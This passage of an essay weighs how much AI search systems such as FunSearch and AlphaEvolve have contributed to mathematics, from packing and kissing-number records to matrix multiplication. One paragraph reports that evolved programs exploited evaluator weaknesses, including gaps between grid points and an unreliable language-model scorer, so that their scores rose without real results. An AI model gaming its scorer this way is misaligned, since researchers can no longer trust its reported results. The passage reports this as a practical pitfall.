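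Packing suits solvers because a small set of formulas describes the whole problem. Each hexagon needs two coordinates and an angle, so 11 hexagons need 33 numbers, and there are 55 pairs that must not overlap. But an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions has 6,523 coordinates and 175,528 pairs. Berthold and colleagues themselves say their approach is less suited to the kissing number problem. A solver also handles one size at a time and returns a list of coordinates, so there is no obvious way for it to find something like AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets, which work for infinitely many primes.

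The solvers didn't settle the hexagon problem either. In principle they can prove that a packing is the best possible, but for six or more shapes the limit they could prove was generally no better than the one from comparing areas. Using them also required human expertise, because somebody had to turn the condition that two hexagons don't overlap into an efficient set of formulas.

Language-model searches have since caught up. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) had a model write three routines, to create, improve and disturb a packing. A classical method called basin-hopping then alternated between disturbing and improving. This also reached 3.9245 for 11 hexagons, and the same program set records for 12, 15 and 16 without further evolution. The two approaches are converging, but they now compete over the fourth decimal place, which supports the skeptics' case.

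Some records are also easier to break than they sound, and breaking one is evidence of mathematical progress only to the extent that people had tried hard to set it. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) reports ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles of varying sizes into a square, at a cost of $27.72 in model calls. The simple solver that Sander started from broke all ten old records before the language model had rewritten anything. Those records were plainly weak, since the one for 102 circles had a smaller total radius than the one for 101, and adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. The model's rewriting then improved the packings further, by about 1% in total.

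### FunSearch without its language model

The language model may still contribute to the search. The FunSearch team tested its contribution by replacing it with hand-written mutations and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The task was to find one of the lists of patterns used to build high-dimensional cap sets. Davis, who obtained exact figures from the team, reports that FunSearch's best run started 1,161 points below the optimum. It was 468 points short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and it reached the optimum after 1,732,100. The version with hand-written mutations needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 points of the optimum.

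The model got further in 840 attempts than random changes to the code did in a million. This is good evidence that it was more than a source of random variation, even though it had almost no information about the problem. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it uses FunSearch's best run and counts attempts instead of computation. Davis adds that after 1.5 million attempts, the version without a model had produced a result that impressed the team. The language model made the search far more efficient, but the evolutionary method could make substantial progress without it.

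### What AlphaEvolve's users concede

The people who have used AlphaEvolve most accept much of the skeptical description. Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* introduces it as a variant of more traditional optimization tools. Georgiev and colleagues write that it excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because it takes time to identify the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

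They also found that it works best when the score can improve gradually. One of their problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, but it counts a near miss the same as a wide gap, so it doesn't improve as the cylinders get closer to touching. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. Many mathematical questions have no such score, and where one is possible, a person may have to invent it.

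Human advice affected the results as much as the score did. Georgiev and colleagues found that an insightful hint in the prompt almost always led to significantly better constructions, as when they told AlphaEvolve what size of Nikodym set to aim for. They say the system simply makes as much use as it can of the advice it gets, and they credit their best results to the combination of human expertise and computing power. Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar effect in ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that is openly available. It found its best packing of 26 circles in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

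The evaluator also needed expert attention, because evolved programs exploited its weaknesses. Besides the functions that dipped below zero between grid points, Georgiev and colleagues mention programs that exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model used for scoring. Such failures don't undermine a construction that someone has checked exactly, but they add to the human work behind each result.

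The study didn't settle any major conjecture either. This is weaker evidence against AlphaEvolve than it sounds, because the system could only have settled a conjecture by finding a counterexample, which is impossible if the conjecture is true.

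## What happened to the records afterwards and where the two sides part

Other searches have already broken many of AlphaEvolve's records. EinsteinArena is a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, study each other's best attempts and discuss them in public threads. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site opened in March 2026 and that its agents had set records on 11 problems by May. AlphaEvolve had held the previous record on nine of them. Some of the margins were tiny. The score for spreading 50 points as widely as possible over a sphere rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721.

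A record that lasts only a year can still be worth setting if it leads to other mathematics. Tao's work on Nikodym sets grew out of a construction that wasn't even a record, while the packing records have mostly led to more packing records. Davis chose the kissing number in 11 dimensions as his example of a result less likely to be fruitful than the human work before it, so it is a fair test of whether these records lead to anything further.

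### Kissing spheres in 11 dimensions

For about 40 years the best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 582 spheres. Ganzhinov, then a doctoral student at Aalto University, first posted his arrangement of 592 in 2022. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, he said in October 2025, five months after AlphaEvolve's result of 593, that the bound was still quite weak and he believed it could go "well beyond 600".

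He was at least partly right. EinsteinArena asked its agents to arrange 594 spheres and scored each attempt by how much the spheres overlapped. Early attempts got stuck at a total overlap of about 0.156, until one agent submitted a quite different arrangement that scored 0.0119. Others refined it, and an agent named KawaiiCorgi switched to a smoother measure of error and reduced the error to about 10^−50. This still wasn't a kissing arrangement, which allows no overlap. But most of the inner products between the vectors, which encode the angles between the spheres, were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. The agent rounded them to those values, and the resulting arrangement was exactly valid.

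The team behind the site then had agents extend the arrangement. They reached 600 fairly easily and found that every arrangement from 594 to 600 contained the same 496 vectors. This prompted a search for more structured solutions with a wider range of coordinates, which reached 604. An open forum therefore found the first sphere beyond AlphaEvolve's record, and a more directed effort found the other ten. AlphaEvolve's arrangement seems to have served mainly as a target.

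The gap between the record and the upper limit of 868 is still wide. AlphaEvolve's extra sphere closed about 0.4% of the gap left by Ganzhinov, and all 12 spheres added since Ganzhinov have closed about 4%. Davis also credits a paper by David de Laat and Nando Leijenhorst with reaching 592 by a second method, but that paper uses semidefinite programming, which lowers the upper limit and doesn't produce arrangements.

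Yang, Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) mention in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that a multi-agent system called the Station has since produced exact 604-point configurations with theorems about their structure. They go further in their own work, where they used an autonomous research system, Qiushi Engine, to raise the lower bound on the kissing number in 19 of the dimensions between 25 and 55, and they explain why the extra spheres fit in each case.

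One of their explanations is short enough to follow in full. Two spheres in a kissing arrangement don't overlap if their directions from the center are at least 60 degrees apart. A known arrangement in 48 dimensions has 52,416,000 spheres. With a 49th dimension, a sphere can be replaced by two, one tilted 30 degrees up into the new dimension and the other 30 degrees down. These two are exactly 60 degrees apart, so they just touch. Tilting several spheres the same way brings them closer together, so this works only for a group whose original directions are at least about 70.5 degrees apart. Qiushi Engine found such a group with 14,154 members. Doubling them adds 14,154 spheres, and one more fits at each pole of the new dimension, which gives 52,430,156.

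Some of the gains in this paper are small. In dimension 49 the previous best was only 16 lower, and in dimensions 25 and 27 Yang and colleagues added a single sphere, as AlphaEvolve did in dimension 11. In dimension 25, though, we know part of why the extra sphere fits. A whole layer of 552 points can move together, keeping all the distances within the layer, and this helps open a gap for one more. A skeptic who objects to AlphaEvolve's 593 only because it is one more than 592 should object to this result too. The better objection to AlphaEvolve's result is that nobody learned why the 593rd sphere fits.

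The records in dimensions 49 to 55 lasted less than six weeks. In November, Kamenetsky (2026) beat all seven in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*. The new records still rely on the theorem about tilted spheres, but Kamenetsky used ordinary local search to enlarge the group from 14,154 spheres to 14,386.

Kamenetsky's paper also shows how a record in a low dimension can help set one in a higher dimension. Adding 11 dimensions instead of one gives many directions in which to tilt, and each pair of opposite points in an 11-dimensional kissing arrangement supplies one. The 604-point arrangement, still the record in his tables, has 302 such pairs, and he uses all of them to set a record of 56,583,474 spheres in dimension 59. His figures imply that one more pair in dimension 11 would add about 13,000 spheres in dimension 59.

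AlphaEvolve's extra sphere would not have helped here. Because 593 is odd, an arrangement of that size has at most 296 opposite pairs, and an arrangement of 592 can already have that many. The requirement also rules out a record that people reached by studying structure. In dimension 12, the best known arrangement had 840 spheres from 1971 until Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026) reached 841 in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*. They found that parts of the known arrangements could flex and used this to choose better starting points for a numerical search. But the 841 spheres don't all come in opposite pairs, so Kamenetsky used an older arrangement of 756 instead.

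Whether a record leads to further results therefore depends much more on its structure than on its size, and can be hard to predict. Machine-found structures are sometimes reused. For example, Yang and colleagues build one of their liftings from blocks of points found by PackingStar, a reinforcement learning system introduced in *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

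Mathematicians apply much the same standard to human records. Cohn and Li (2024) raised the bounds in dimensions 17 to 21, by 384 spheres in dimension 17 and by 2,048 in dimension 21. Anqi Li, then an undergraduate, had tried giving the most common type of point an odd number of minus signs in its coordinates, where earlier arrangements used an even number. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’* reports that other mathematicians were more interested in the pair's method than in the gains. It isn't clear why changing the signs makes room for more spheres, and Henry Cohn told the magazine that he was "still unnerved by it". The result is still valuable because the change worked in five dimensions and broke the habit of using an even number of minus signs.

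### Multiplying four-by-four matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result outside geometry is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The textbook method needs 64, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each 4-by-4 matrix into four 2-by-2 blocks, then using his method both on the blocks and inside them, takes 49.

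Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied recursively. A 16-by-16 matrix is a 4-by-4 grid of 4-by-4 blocks, so the same method works on the grid and then inside each block. Each level makes the matrix four times as wide and multiplies the number of multiplications by 48. For matrices of width n, that number grows like n to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. A matrix of width 1,024 takes five levels and needs about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million. The best theoretical methods have an exponent of about 2.37 but, as Davis notes, are completely impractical.

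Shmuel Winograd already had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, but it can't call itself. It rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The left side is part of an entry in the resulting matrix, with the x's from a row of the first matrix and the y's from a column of the second. The product x₁x₂ is the same for the whole row and y₁y₂ for the whole column, so the method computes each only once. That makes 32 multiplications for the entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns. But expanding the brackets gives y₂x₂ where the left side has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks, because the order matters when multiplying matrices. The identity therefore fails at the first level of recursion.

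AlphaEvolve's method doesn't depend on the order of multiplication, but it uses complex numbers, and Davis objected to this in June 2025. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the method would need between 50 and 144. The objection is strong in practice. Complex arithmetic doesn't change the exponent and at most triples the total number of multiplications, but Strassen's method uses only about 2% more per level of recursion. If the total did triple, AlphaEvolve's method would need 54 levels to use fewer multiplications than Strassen's, which means matrices with more than 10^32 rows.

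Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic turned AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only rational numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2026, first circulated in June 2025). They started from the fact that (AV)(V⁻¹B) equals AB for any invertible matrix V. Changing coordinates in this way, and similarly on the left of A and the right of B, turns one multiplication method into another with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. The hard part was finding a change that removed the complex numbers from all 48 products at once.

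Dumas and colleagues found it through symmetry. They identified a group of 32 changes of coordinates that only shuffle AlphaEvolve's 48 products. Under this group the products form two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and each family can be generated from a single product. They therefore only needed a change of coordinates that made two products rational, along with the four symmetries that generate the group. The resulting method works for real matrices from the first level of recursion, which fully answers Davis's objection about complex numbers.

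AlphaEvolve's result only tied an earlier one by number of multiplications. Igor Kaporin had announced a similar method with 48 complex multiplications in 2024, using numerical least squares and no language model. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) points out that later work showed no version of Kaporin's scheme avoids complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme has a version that does, which made it more useful, although nobody had scored that property. The same paper derives another version from it with the slowest known growth of rounding errors, by one measure, among methods faster than the textbook one.

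People learned something from AlphaEvolve's output, but not why 48 multiplications are enough. Dumas and colleagues write that the origins of such symmetries remain unclear. Similarly, Ellenberg's cap set symmetry showed the team where to search next but didn't explain why the best sets are so large. Such partial understanding can be enough for practical purposes.

### Sums and differences

On another of AlphaEvolve's problems, people overtook it almost at once. The problem is to find how far differences can outnumber sums in very large sets of numbers, as measured by an exponent. In the set {0, 1, 3}, for example, adding two members (which may be the same) gives six different totals, while subtracting one from the other gives seven different results. Subtraction can produce more because the order matters.

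Here too, a single finite set is enough to prove a general bound. If a set of whole numbers from 0 to m has S distinct sums and D distinct differences, then under mild conditions the exponent is at least 1 + log(D/S)/log(2m + 1). For {0, 1, 3} this is about 1.079. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.1447, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Within a few weeks Robert Gerbicz reached 1.17305 with an explicit construction, and Fan Zheng then improved this in the fifth decimal place.

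Gerbicz's gain was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's, which supports the skeptics' view that some of the old records were weak. Yet both men named AlphaEvolve in their papers' titles, so its result evidently led them to work on the problem. A record can be useful simply by drawing attention to a question that few people were working on.

### Constructions that settled questions

A construction that settles a question is harder to dismiss, and AI systems produced some in 2026. One concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map has a polynomial inverse, which undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is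 the same nonzero number everywhere.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Verifying it takes little more than computing a determinant and showing that two different points map to the same point.

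The counterexample is a construction, like a cap set, and program search could have attempted the problem. An evaluator could require each map to send two chosen points to the same place, and score the map by how far its determinant is from constant. But Tao's remark suggests that trial and error would have needed a great deal of mathematical guidance to find it.

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is less like what FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n to any fixed power above 1. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI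 model disproved this in May and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

No single set of points could have refuted the conjecture, because it is about growth as the number of points increases. Even an excellent arrangement of a million points is compatible with it. A refutation requires a family of arrangements and a proof that covers infinitely many sizes. AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode might have suggested a family, but OpenAI's model also supplied the proof.

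These two results suggest that the objection to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve is to constructions that improve a bound slightly and give nobody a new idea, not to constructions in general. Few people would call the Jacobian counterexample incremental, even if it explains little. The objection can still apply to results from more capable AI.

Elliptic curves, which are defined by equations such as y² = x³ − 2, are a recent example. The rank of a curve measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. That is fast, but the main question is whether ranks have any upper limit. A curve of rank 32 only rules out a limit below 32, and no single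 curve could settle the question.
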